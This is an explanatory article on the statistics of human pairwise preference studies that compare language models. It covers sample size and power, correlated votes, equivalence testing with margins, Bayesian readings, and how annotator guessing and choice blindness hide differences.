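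A pilot with 28 wins in 50 judgements has a Wilson interval of about 42 to 69 percent. If the true win rate is 69 percent, about 74 judgements would be enough to detect the difference from 50 percent. If it is 50 percent, no number would be enough because there is no difference to detect, and if it is 45 percent, the tested model is the weaker one. A single vote in the pilot also greatly changes the estimated number of judgements needed. With one more win, the formula gives 411, and with one fewer it gives 1,644. Even if the true rate were exactly 56 percent, about a quarter of such pilots would show the tested model level or behind.

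Lee describes pilots as a way to screen for the size of an effect, which they can do crudely. Forty-five wins in 50 would show that a small study is sufficient. But a pilot result near 50 percent can't distinguish a gap that takes 400 judgements to detect from one that takes 4,000. Card and colleagues warn against the related mistake of computing a finished experiment's power from its observed effect.

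A sounder method is to start from the smallest gap that would matter. If a lab would switch models for a true win rate of 55 percent but not for 52, it should plan for 55, which takes about 1,050 decisive judgements. The sample size then depends on what the lab considers important rather than on 50 noisy votes. A lab that can't collect that many judgements will know in advance which differences its study will probably miss.

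### How large are published studies?

Card and colleagues examined human evaluations in papers from EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language processing. They looked at rating scales, the most commonly reported format, and found 117 comparisons between a new model and its best baseline in 41 papers. Of these comparisons, 69 percent used 100 items or fewer, and only 18 percent used more than 200. Each item usually had three annotations.

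They then used several large datasets to estimate how much ratings vary between items and between annotators, and simulated experiments with that variation. With three annotators and 100 items, a typical study could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results are for ratings, so the numbers don't apply directly to win rates, but small samples with few annotators are a problem for win rates too.

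A more recent survey suggests that the habits have lasted. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers 284 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer generated texts. About 22 percent used pairwise comparison. Among papers that gave the numbers, the median was 170 annotated samples and three annotators. None used a power calculation to choose its sample size, only 9 percent reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals, and 15 percent didn't state how many samples they used. The survey counted a detail as reported if a paper mentioned it at all, so fuller reporting was probably rarer still.

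The median is higher than in 2019, though the two surveys covered different kinds of evaluation and may not have counted samples in the same way. The increase makes little difference when the true win rate is near 50 percent. A pairwise study with 170 independent decisive judgements would detect a true win rate of 55 percent only about 22 percent of the time.

### Three votes on one item are not three observations

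The calculations so far assume independent judgements, but many studies collect three votes on each of 100 items and report 300 judgements. If one answer is clearly better, all three annotators will tend to choose it, so the second and third votes add less information than votes on new items would.

The size of the loss depends on the number of votes per item, m, and on the correlation between two votes on the same item, r. A correlation of 0 means that one annotator's vote gives no clue to another's beyond the overall win rate, and a correlation of 1 means that they always agree. Each vote contributes its own variance and also varies together with the m − 1 other votes on the item. This multiplies the variance of the win rate by the design effect:

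design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

In this example, each of 100 items gets three votes, and votes on the same item have a correlation of 0.4. At a 50 percent win rate, that correlation means two annotators agree on 70 percent of items, close to the 71 percent that Patwardhan and colleagues found among their expert graders. The design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8, so the effective sample size is 300 / 1.8, or about 167. The 95 percent interval around 50 percent is then plus or minus 7.6 points, compared with 5.7 for 300 independent votes. The extra votes still narrow the interval, which would be plus or minus 9.8 points with one vote per item.

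Adding more annotators soon stops helping. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives 1/r as the upper limit on the effective number of ratings per item, where r is the correlation between ratings of the same item. With a correlation of 0.4, the limit is 2.5 per item, so 100 items are equivalent to at most 250 independent judgements, however many annotators rate them, while 300 items with one vote each would give 300.

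The paper concerns language models that rate the same item repeatedly, where the correlations are much higher. In one set of tests they ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, which made ten ratings worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Using different models as judges helps only partly, because they often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured these shared errors among nine models from seven families and found that the panel was worth about two independent judges. People usually disagree more than that, so their votes provide more information, but rarely as much as the same number of independent votes would.

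Lee's results seem at first to contradict this. He compared ordinary standard errors for the Arena votes with standard errors that allow for any correlation between votes on the same prompt. The two were practically identical, so he concluded that the correlation was negligible.

Arena users write their own prompts, so for any given pair of models, more than 99.9 percent of prompts appeared only once, and only one prompt in the whole dataset appeared twice. With one vote per prompt, m is 1 and the design effect is 1 + 0 × r = 1, whatever the correlation r. Lee's finding is correct for the Arena, but it doesn't show how much three annotators would agree on the same item. A researcher who used it to justify counting 300 votes on 100 items as 300 observations would report an interval about a quarter too narrow.

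Lee's appendix also shows that even a slight correlation shared by all the judgements can make a small gap impossible to detect. Such a correlation could arise if, for instance, an ambiguous instruction pushed every annotator a little in the same direction. Detecting a five-point gap takes 1,051 judgements if they are independent and 1,174 if they share a correlation of 0.0001. With a correlation of 0.001, no number of judgements is enough, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1 / 0.001 = 1,000.

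### A few annotators with different tastes

Votes can also be correlated because the same person cast them. If the tested model writes at length, an annotator's preference for brevity or detail will affect all of their votes.

The same formula applies, with m now the number of votes per person. Small correlations matter more because m is larger. If each annotator judges 20 items and the correlation between two votes by the same person is only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9.

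*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* shows how much this can change a conclusion. Seven students each compared 20 pairs of short stories, one by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by the earlier GPT-4o, and chose GPT-5's story in 60.0 percent of the 140 votes. If the votes were independent, the Wilson interval would be about 52 to 68 percent, and GPT-5's win would be modest but statistically significant.

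The researchers instead used a statistical model that allows some pairs to be more one-sided than others and some annotators to lean more towards one system. It gave an interval of 43.4 to 77.5 percent, about as wide as 30 independent votes would produce. Because the interval includes 50 percent, it doesn't establish which system readers prefer. The researchers estimated that practically all of the extra variation in this comparison came from the annotators. Differences between annotators were larger than differences between pairs in 12 of the 18 combinations of systems and questions.

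Across all 60 pairs, two students agreed on the better story only 51.9 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Votes on the same pair were therefore close to independent, with a correlation of about 0.04. The larger problem was that the 140 votes came from only seven readers. An effective sample size calculated from that correlation alone could be well over 100, but it would not account for the small number of readers.

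Taori and colleagues used only five annotators to evaluate Alpaca and did not report each one's results, so readers cannot calculate how much the annotators differed. If each annotator made about 36 of the 179 decisive judgements, and votes by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size would be about 65. The interval would then widen from 43 to 58 percent to roughly 38 to 62 percent.

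Whether to include uncertainty from the choice of annotators depends on the claim. If a company wants to know which model its own five editors prefer, those five are the whole population, and only the choice of items adds uncertainty. Most papers make claims about users or people in general, so five annotators are a sample of five, however many items each one judges.

### More people or more prompts?

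*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) shows how the two kinds of uncertainty can be confused. The paper introduces COALA, a method that adds a small network to a frozen language model and trains it to steer the model towards answers that people prefer. Feng and Pilanci surveyed 107 people, 50 from a deep learning class and 57 from the technology industry. For each of 25 educational questions and 25 openings for film reviews, participants saw four answers, one from COALA and one from each of three other training methods, and chose the most helpful answer or the most positive review.

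People chose COALA's answer 39.1 percent of the time on the educational questions and 42.7 percent on the reviews. With four options, people would choose each method 25 percent of the time, not 50, if all were equally good. Feng and Pilanci reported 95 percent intervals of plus or minus 9.2 and 9.4 percentage points, using the normal approximation with n = 107.

That sample size would be right if 107 people had answered a single question, but each of these win rates is an average over 25 questions, so it is based on up to 2,675 choices. It is still uncertain because a different group of 107 people or a different set of 25 questions might have produced a different win rate.

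The published interval covers only the first part, and does so under the most pessimistic assumption. Using n = 107 treats a person's 25 choices as no more informative than one, as if anyone who preferred COALA once would do so every time. If all 2,675 choices were independent, the interval for the reviews would be only plus or minus 1.9 points. The correct interval for this part is somewhere between the two, and calculating it would require each person's answers.

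The published interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Feng and Pilanci list results for seven of the review prompts, and COALA's share ranges from 29.9 to 66.4 percent. On a prompt about the director's vision, another method, ORPO, beat it 57.0 to 34.6. The standard deviation of the seven shares is about 14 points. If all 25 prompts varied that much, the choice of prompts alone would produce a standard error of 14 / √25 = 2.8 points, or an interval of 5 to 6 points either way. Recruiting more participants would hardly reduce this uncertainty.

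Combining this with the most pessimistic figure for people gives about plus or minus 11 points. COALA's 42.7 percent on the reviews is still clearly above 25 percent, so the main finding there holds. On the educational questions, its lead over DPO, the closest competitor, is less certain. COALA scored 39.1 percent and DPO 28.8 percent, and their published intervals overlap.

A near-even pairwise result wouldn't have such a wide margin. Suppose 107 people each judged the same 25 pairs, with a correlation of 0.4 between two votes on the same pair. Their 2,675 judgements would have an effective sample size of about 62, whereas 100 people who each judged a different pair would give an effective sample size of 100. A study with many participants but few prompts can therefore look much more precise than it is.

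### One answer per prompt

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give a good answer to a prompt on one attempt and a poor one on the next. Pairwise studies usually take only one answer per prompt from each model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between attempts "prediction noise" and distinguishes it from "data noise", which comes from which questions were used. The total variance is the sum of the two.

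Suppose the tested model has a 70 percent chance of winning on half of all prompts and a 30 percent chance on the other half, with these chances calculated over new answers and new annotators. Its true win rate is 50 percent. Differences between prompts contribute a variance of 0.2² = 0.04, since each prompt's chance is 0.2 away from the average. The outcome on any one prompt has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The total is 0.25, which equals p(1 − p) in the original formula. With one judgement on each of 100 independent prompts, the ordinary standard error of 5 points therefore already includes the randomness of the answers, and adding it again would count it twice.

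Much of the uncertainty remains even when the prompts stay the same. If the researchers kept the same 100 prompts but generated new answers and collected new judgements, the new win rate would typically differ from the original by about 6.5 points. A 50 percent result could easily become 44 or 56 with no change in either model. A loss on one prompt is also poor evidence that a model is weak on that kind of request, because another answer from the same model might have won.

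More votes on the same two answers can't remove this randomness. The researchers in the story study kept one story per system for each premise, and all seven students read the same stories. If GPT-5 happened to produce an unusually weak story, it could lose up to seven votes. New stories from the same premise would have made the votes on that premise less alike and therefore more informative.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* lists the random seed used in training as another source of prediction noise, since two runs of the same procedure can produce models of different quality. All the items in a study share one trained model, so the variation between judgements doesn't include this noise. Alpaca's interval of 43 to 58 percent therefore applies only to the model the judges saw, not to others trained the same way.

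## When is a near-50 percent result evidence that two models are equal?

A near-50 percent result is evidence that two models are about equal if the study was precise enough to rule out any difference large enough to matter. Researchers can test this by choosing a margin, such as 5 or 10 points, and checking whether the true win rate lies within that distance of 50 percent. They need a margin because no study can show that the true rate is exactly 50 percent, since a rate of 50.1 percent would produce almost the same results. With some luck, a study with 100 judgements can show that the rate is within 10 points of 50 percent, but it is too small to show that the rate is within 5.

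### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

A small study will usually find no significant difference between two models whether or not people prefer one of them, so a non-significant result does not show that the models are equal, though papers often treat it as if it does. For example, if people prefer one model 70 percent of the time, about 85 percent of studies with 10 decisive judgements will find no significant difference, because only a split of 9 to 1 or wider is significant. If a non-significant result counted as equality, studies with fewer judgements would be more likely to find such models equal.

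Reading a non-significant result as evidence of no effect is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature, according to Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 psychology articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 76 to 85 percent of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as a sign of no effect. Lee warns against the same mistake in preference studies, where an inconclusive result often reflects too few judgements rather than equal models.

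### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that the models are equal. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that they differ by at least the margin, and researchers must gather enough data to reject it. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, which Lakens (2017) explained for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*.

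Suppose a model wins 50 of 100 decisive judgements and the margin is 10 points. One test checks whether the true win rate could be 40 percent or lower. At a true rate of 40 percent, the model would win 50 or more times in only 2.7 percent of studies, so the test rejects that possibility at the usual 5 percent threshold. The other test rejects a true rate of 60 percent or higher in the same way. Because both tests reject these rates, the result shows equivalence within 10 points. With a margin of 5 points, neither test can reject, because a model with a true win rate of 45 percent would win 50 or more times in about 18 percent of studies.

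A quicker way to get the same answer is to check the 90 percent confidence interval. The models count as equivalent if it lies entirely inside the margin. For 50 wins in 100, the standard error is 5 points, so the interval is 50 plus or minus 8.2 points (1.645 standard errors), or 41.8 to 58.2 percent. That shows equivalence within a margin of 10 points but not 5. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each of the two tests allows a 5 percent error on its own side. The true rate can't be both too low and too high, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5 percent.

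A non-inferiority test uses only the lower end of the interval. Here the lower end is 41.8 percent, which is above 40, so the tested model is not worse than the baseline by more than 10 points. The test does not limit how much better the model could be. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this test when a new model has some other advantage, such as lower cost. A model with 60 wins in 100 has a 90 percent interval of about 52 to 68 percent. It passes a non-inferiority test but fails an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points, because it may be better than the baseline by more than 10 points.

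Alpaca's 90 wins in 179 comparisons give a 90 percent interval of 44.1 to 56.4 percent, which is within 10 points of 50 percent but not within 5. With an effective sample size of 65, as in the earlier example, the interval would be 40.1 to 60.5 percent. At a 10-point margin, Alpaca would then narrowly pass a non-inferiority test but narrowly fail the equivalence test. Taori and colleagues did not specify a margin, so either conclusion depends on the margin a reader chooses.

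A difference test and an equivalence test check different things, so a study can pass both or neither. The table uses an equivalence margin of 5 points.

| Result | 90% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 wins in 1,000 | 47.4 to 52.6 | No | Yes |
| 5,200 wins in 10,000 | 51.2 to 52.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 650 wins in 1,000 | 62.5 to 67.5 | Yes | No |
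| 50 wins in 100 | 41.8 to 58.2 | No | No |

A result can pass both tests when a large study detects a difference too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares how well models solve puzzles in English and Korean, detected a difference between the languages for four of 12 models. The differences were at most 4.8 points, well inside the paper's margin of 10 points.

Many results are inconclusive. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a compressed version of it, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. All used tests with an answer key, and 71 percent showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

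### How many judgements does equivalence take?

Suppose two models are exactly equal. The study passes if the observed win rate is close enough to 50 percent that 1.645 standard errors still fit between it and the edge of the margin. In 80 percent of studies, the observed rate will be within 1.282 standard errors of 50 percent. The study therefore has 80 percent power if the margin m equals 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.926 standard errors. The standard error is 0.5/√n, so the number of decisive judgements needed is:

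n ≈ 2.14 / m²

A non-inferiority test can fail on only one side, so 0.842 replaces 1.282 and the constant falls to 1.55.

| Margin | Judgements for equivalence | Judgements for non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 95 | 69 |
| 10 points | 214 | 155 |
| 5 points | 856 | 618 |
| 2 points | 5,350 | 3,860 |

Showing equivalence within 5 points takes slightly more judgements than the 785 needed to detect a difference of 5 points with the same power.

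The 50 wins in 100 that passed the equivalence test with a 10-point margin were a lucky result. Only 49, 50 or 51 wins would have passed, and two equal models produce one of those scores 24 percent of the time. With 100 judgements, the margin must be at least 14.6 points to give two equal models an 80 percent chance of passing (80 percent power). A margin that wide would count a model as equal to its baseline even if people preferred it 64 percent of the time, which is equivalent to an Elo lead of about 100 points.

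These numbers are minimums because they assume a true win rate of exactly 50 percent. If the true rate is 52 percent and the margin is 5 points, the true rate is only 3 points from the nearer limit, and the study needs about 1,720 judgements instead of 856.

The formula also assumes independent judgements, so a study needs more votes when they are correlated. If three annotators judge each item and their votes on it have a correlation of 0.4, the study needs about 1,540 votes on 514 items to match 856 independent judgements. A small panel may never reach the required number, however many items it judges. If votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, five annotators can supply the equivalent of at most 5 / 0.05 = 100 independent judgements, which is too few to establish equivalence within 5 points for people in general.

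### How to justify a margin

The best way to justify a margin is to base it on a decision that depends on it. A company that would switch to a cheaper model even if users preferred the old one 55 percent of the time has a non-inferiority margin of 5 points. Researchers can also set a margin by asking the people affected. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, which patients rate on a 100 mm line. The margin is 9 mm, the difference at which patients report feeling slightly better rather than the same.

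Another approach is to compare the margin with differences between known models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because its groups of models were 30 to 48 points apart. For win rates, a margin of 10 points, or about 70 Elo points, would count about one in six of Lee's Chatbot Arena pairs and two in five of his BigCodeArena pairs as equal. It would also be larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring models at the top of a leaderboard.

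Some researchers derive the margin from the spread of the ratings, which is harder to defend. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a small model with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini using people's ratings on a five-point scale. It used a margin of 0.25 points, on the grounds that this was stricter than a common rule of half a standard deviation, which would have allowed 0.44. The 90 percent interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.229, so the models passed, but they would have failed with a margin of 0.2. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, because 3 points was about 0.2 standard deviations and because annotators typically disagreed by more than 3 points.

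A standard deviation measures how much ratings vary, not how much a difference matters. When the win rate is near 50 percent, win-or-loss judgements have a standard deviation of about 50 points, so the half-a-standard-deviation rule would give a margin of about 25 points. A model that people preferred almost three times as often as the baseline would then count as its equal. Disagreement between annotators is a poor basis for the margin for a similar reason, because careless annotators would make it wider.

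Margins from other fields don't transfer easily either. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) compares its margin with the 8 and 12 points used in two drug trials, but those points measure patients' outcomes and don't help us judge how much a preference between two answers matters.

If researchers have no practical or theoretical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that their study has the power to detect. With 100 judgements, that is about 15 percentage points. The claim would then be "equal to within 15 points", which is weak, but readers could see the margin.

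### Why the margin must come first

Any near-even result supports a claim of equivalence if the margin is wide enough. For example, 50 wins in 100 comparisons passes an equivalence test at any margin above about 8.2 percentage points. A researcher who has already seen the confidence interval can choose a margin of 10 points and find a reason for it, but then the test's 5 percent limit on false claims of equivalence no longer holds.

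*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) shows how much a finding of equivalence can depend on a small change in the margin. The paper compares language models that route text through their internal sub-networks in different ways, and measures each model's prediction error, or loss. Five of ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. The paper reported both results, but reporting only the second would have made the evidence look much more conclusive.

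*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) avoids the problem by preregistering a 2-point margin for one comparison and keeping it for every later comparison of accuracy. If a study has no such margin, publishing the 90 percent interval at least lets readers apply their own margin. Lakens asks authors who claim equivalence in an abstract to state the margin there too.

### Singh's audit of 16 equivalence claims

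In August 2026, Singh published an audit of how developers support claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. He collected 17 claims from research papers, model cards and company documentation, then dropped one because the sentence he had recorded did not appear in its source. None of the remaining 16 had a margin declared in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number that was itself a test result. None came with the item-by-item results that an outsider would need to repeat the comparison.

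The audit covers accuracy on tests with an answer key, not human preference, and Singh does not present the 16 sources as representative of the field. He also does not call any of the claims false. He calculated how many test items each claim needed, using a 2-point margin he had registered beforehand. Eleven claims reported enough information to check, and ten of those had used enough items. The exception was the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, which used 1,838 items but needed 2,010.

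His formula is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

Here d is the share of items on which exactly one of the two models is right. Only these items affect the difference in accuracy, so comparing two models that rarely disagree requires fewer items in total.

The 0.842 is too small. It is the 80 percent quantile of the bell curve, the value that 80 percent of results fall below. An equivalence test can fail on either side, so only 10 percent of studies may fail on each, and the formula should use the 90 percent quantile, 1.282, as Lakens's planning formula does. With Singh's sample sizes, two equal models have a 60 percent chance of passing instead of 80. The correct sample sizes are 39 percent larger, which raises his typical requirement for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, from 2,164 items to about 3,000. Because of the same mistake, he says that detecting a difference takes more items than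 showing equivalence at the same margin. With the right quantile, equivalence takes slightly more, as Lakens noted.

The correction changes the audit's result only for the GPTQ claim. Singh considered that claim undecided because he had to estimate how often the models disagreed, and a lower estimate reduced the requirement to 1,364 items, fewer than the paper's 1,838. After the correction, his main estimate requires about 2,780 items and the lower one about 1,890, so the paper has too few in both cases. The other ten claims still have enough items.

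Most of these developers therefore had enough data to support a claim of equivalence within 2 points, but had not set a margin. A preference study with 100 judgements usually has neither enough data nor a set margin. Preference studies also need more items for the same margin, because in these studies d is the share of judgements that are decisive. In Singh's collection, the median d, the share of items on which one model was right and the other wrong, was 12 percent. A preference study in which 65 percent of judgements are decisive needs more than five times as many items.

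### TextSeal and 4,737 ties

In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran a preference study large enough for an equivalence test, and they set a margin. TextSeal is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that makes its text identifiable later. The Meta researchers wanted to show that it didn't make answers noticeably worse. They had strong reason to expect this because they designed the watermark so that, on average over its secret keys, each next word keeps its original probability.

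The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answer 6,000 questions with and without the watermark. Of these, 2,000 were in English and 1,000 each in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. Three annotators judged each pair without knowing which answer had the watermark. They could prefer either answer, call both good or call both bad. The researchers took the majority verdict and counted "both good" and "both bad" as ties, along with items on which all three annotators chose different options.

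The watermarked answer won 643 items and the ordinary one 620, with 4,737 ties, so the watermarked answer won 50.9 percent of decisive items. Sander and colleagues found no difference with an ordinary significance test. They then tested for equivalence using the net difference (wins minus losses, as a share of all items) with a margin of 5 points. The final column of the table below shows the 90 percent interval for the decisive win rate, calculated from the published counts.

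| Language | Wins / ties / losses | Decisive win rate | Net difference | Verdict at 5 points net | 90% interval, decisive win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 124 / 1,730 / 146 | 45.9% | −1.1 | Equivalent | 40.9 to 50.9 |
| Arabic | 201 / 618 / 181 | 52.6% | +2.0 | Not shown | 48.4 to 56.8 |
| Chinese | 84 / 842 / 74 | 53.2% | +1.0 | Equivalent | 46.6 to 59.7 |
| Hindi | 91 / 820 / 89 | 50.6% | +0.2 | Equivalent | 44.4 to 56.7 |
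| Japanese | 143 / 727 / 130 | 52.4% | +1.3 | Equivalent | 47.4 to 57.4 |
| Overall | 643 / 4,737 / 620 | 50.9% | +0.4 | Equivalent | 48.6 to 53.2 |

The overall result is strong evidence that the two models are about equal. The net difference has a 90 percent interval of −0.6 to +1.4 points, and the win rate excluding ties is also within 5 points of 50 percent. The results for individual languages depend on how the researchers treated ties. When ties are excluded, no language meets the 5-point margin for equality.

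A margin of 5 points on the net difference becomes more lenient as ties increase. In English, annotators chose a winner on only 13.5 percent of items, so the watermarked answers could have lost 68 percent of those decisive items and stayed within the margin. In Arabic, 38.2 percent of items were decisive, and the same margin allowed a decisive win rate between about 43 and 57 percent. Arabic narrowly missed equivalence (p = 0.062) because its annotators chose a winner more often. Its decisive win rate was almost the same as in Japanese and closer to even than in Chinese.

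Sander and colleagues argue that ties are direct evidence that people can't tell the answers apart. That is reasonable for a watermark, since a user who sees no difference has lost nothing. But two bad answers may tie even if the watermark would spoil a good one, and annotators called both answers bad in 1,157 of the ties. Another 706 ties were items on which the annotators all gave different verdicts. In Arabic, "both bad" outnumbered "both good" by 287 to 168.

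How ties are counted can also decide the result of a small study. Wang and colleagues' 25 wins, 10 ties and 25 losses have a 90 percent interval of 40.3 to 59.7 percent if each tie counts as half a win, which is just inside a margin of 10 points. If ties are excluded, the interval is about 38 to 62 percent, which is too wide to show that the models are equal within that margin. Researchers who fix a margin in advance therefore need to specify the win-rate formula as well as the number of points.

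### A Bayesian reading

A Bayes factor can directly express support for equality. It is the probability of the observed result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If two models are exactly equal, the chance of exactly 50 wins in 100 is 8.0 percent. Calculating the probability under the alternative hypothesis requires a prior, which specifies how plausible each true win rate was before the study.

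A common choice is a uniform prior, which treats every win rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. In 100 comparisons, every number of wins from 0 to 100 is then equally likely, so 50 wins has a probability of 1/101, or about 1 percent. If the models are exactly equal, that probability is about 8 percent, so the result favours exact equality by about 8 to 1.

The evidence for equality is much weaker under a Beta(50,50) prior, a bell-shaped distribution centred on 50 percent with 95 percent of its weight between about 40 and 60. Under this prior, the chance of 50 wins is 5.6 percent, and the Bayes factor for exact equality is only 1.4 to 1. If someone initially considered equality and inequality equally likely, their probability of exact equality would rise to 89 percent with the uniform prior but only 59 percent with the concentrated one.

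The same data give different support for equality because the alternatives differ. The uniform prior puts 80 percent of its weight on win rates below 40 or above 60 percent, which make a 50–50 score unlikely, so most of the 8-to-1 support for equality is evidence against these large gaps. The concentrated prior puts most of its weight on small gaps, which are hard to distinguish from no gap with only 100 judgements. Even 500 wins in 1,000 would favour exact equality by only 3.3 to 1 over the concentrated prior, compared with 25 to 1 over the uniform one.

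Neither prior is right for every study. Large gaps are common when models of all kinds are compared, as in Lee's Arena data. But researchers who choose a strong baseline for a published comparison often have reason to expect a close result, which makes the smaller Bayes factor more realistic. Exact equality is unlikely for two separately trained models, though it is plausible for one model with and without a watermark.

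It is more useful to ask how probable it is that the true win rate lies within the margin. With a uniform prior, 50 wins in 100 give a probability of 96 percent for a margin of 10 points and 69 percent for a margin of 5. This agrees with the equivalence test, which passed at 10 and failed at 5. With a Beta(50,50) prior, the probabilities rise to over 99 percent for 10 points and 84 percent for 5, but that prior contains as much information as 98 earlier judgements split 49 to 49. It already gave probabilities of 96 and 68 percent before anyone had judged an item.

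## What can a score of 50 percent hide?

A score of 50 percent can hide a clear difference between two models, even in a study large enough to pass an equivalence test. Annotators who guess pull any result towards 50 percent. A model can be much better on some prompts and much worse on others, so that its wins and losses cancel out. Annotators may also prefer a well-presented answer without noticing that it is wrong. Collecting more judgements of the same kind doesn't fix these problems, and the confidence interval doesn't reflect them.

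### What guessing does to a win rate

Suppose annotators guess on a share g of judgements and take care over the rest. Guesses favour each model half the time. If careful annotators would give the tested model a win rate of p, then:

observed rate = (1 − g)p + g/2

If 40 percent of judgements are guesses (g = 40 percent), a win rate of 65 percent becomes 0.6 × 65 + 20 = 59 percent. The gap from 50 percent shrinks from 15 points to 9. The number of judgements needed is inversely proportional to the square of this gap, so it grows by a factor of 1/0.6², or about 2.8. For 90 percent power, Lee's formula gives 117 decisive judgements without guessing and 325 with it. With 100 decisive judgements, a study would detect the difference about 38 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent without guessing.

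If software places the answers randomly, an annotator who always picks the one on the left favours each model half the time. These votes pull the score towards 50 percent, just as random votes do.

Guessing by annotators makes a difference harder to find, so researchers looking for one have a reason to prevent guessing, while those hoping to show equality have the opposite incentive. If every annotator guessed, a study with 1,000 judgements would still pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin about 87 percent of the time. If annotators guessed on 40 percent of judgements, a model could pass with a preference gap of up to 8.3 points in the remaining judgements (5/0.6).

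Researchers usually don't know g, but if they did, they could reverse the formula. An observed 50 percent would stay at 50, but with 100 judgements and g at 40 percent, the interval would widen from plus or minus 9.8 points to plus or minus 16.3.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much random votes could change the Chatbot Arena ranking. They replaced 10 percent of 55,000 votes on 64 models with random ones and followed three of the models. One stayed in 21st place, one rose from 39th to 34th, and one fell from 36th to 41st. A win rate would change less, since 10 percent guessing only lowers 65 percent to 63.5 percent. Ranks change more easily because many models have similar ratings. Zhao and colleagues knew of no study of how carefully visitors vote, so they could not estimate the real share of guesses.

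Paid crowd workers vary too. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) gave 34 workers a qualification test of 25 comparisons and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own verdicts more than 70 percent of the time. They later dropped another worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Some of the rejected workers may have been careful but had different tastes. A study without such a test would have used them all.

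### Choice blindness

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly annotators hold their preferences. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each read 20 short conversations and chose the better of two AI responses to each. After ten of these choices, a page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the participant to justify the choice. Four of those ten times, the page showed the response that the participant had rejected.

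Participants failed to report 91 percent of the 200 swaps (95 percent confidence interval: 86.2 to 94.2 percent). Thirty-nine of the 50 participants reported none of their four swaps. One participant chose a response explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate" even though it called Lucifer a planet.

The 91 percent is not an estimate of g, because people can choose an answer for a good reason and still miss a swap a moment later, when they can no longer compare the two side by side. Some of the justifications matched the participant's original choice, and 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, in many cases only in a questionnaire afterwards. The experiment is better evidence that a written explanation does not prove a participant voted carefully. Zhao and colleagues had suggested asking for explanations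 to discourage careless voting, but Wu's participants wrote justifications for swapped answers that were as long as those for answers they had chosen, and took as much time over them.

Another of Wu's results is more direct evidence about guessing. His pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences, and his participants agreed with the existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the original annotators 63 percent of the time. If Wu's participants matched 63 percent of the labels when they judged carefully and 50 percent when they guessed, they guessed on about half of the pairs. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the gap between the two rates must come from differences in taste and in the choice of pairs.

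### Does low agreement mean careless annotators?

Agreement between annotators is often low in recent preference data. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, three annotators chose the better of two responses. The three pairs of annotators agreed 61.2, 49.1 and 62.6 percent of the time, and Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.23. The same annotators agreed 74.6 percent of the time on average on another two-way judgement, so they were probably not clicking at random.

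*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two larger collections, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, with four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, with three to five each). Annotators preferred different answers on 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where the disagreement was slight. A version of kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

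They then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why people disagreed, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length differences were a cause in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20 and 32 percent, and errors in the answers in 14 and 24 percent. They concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

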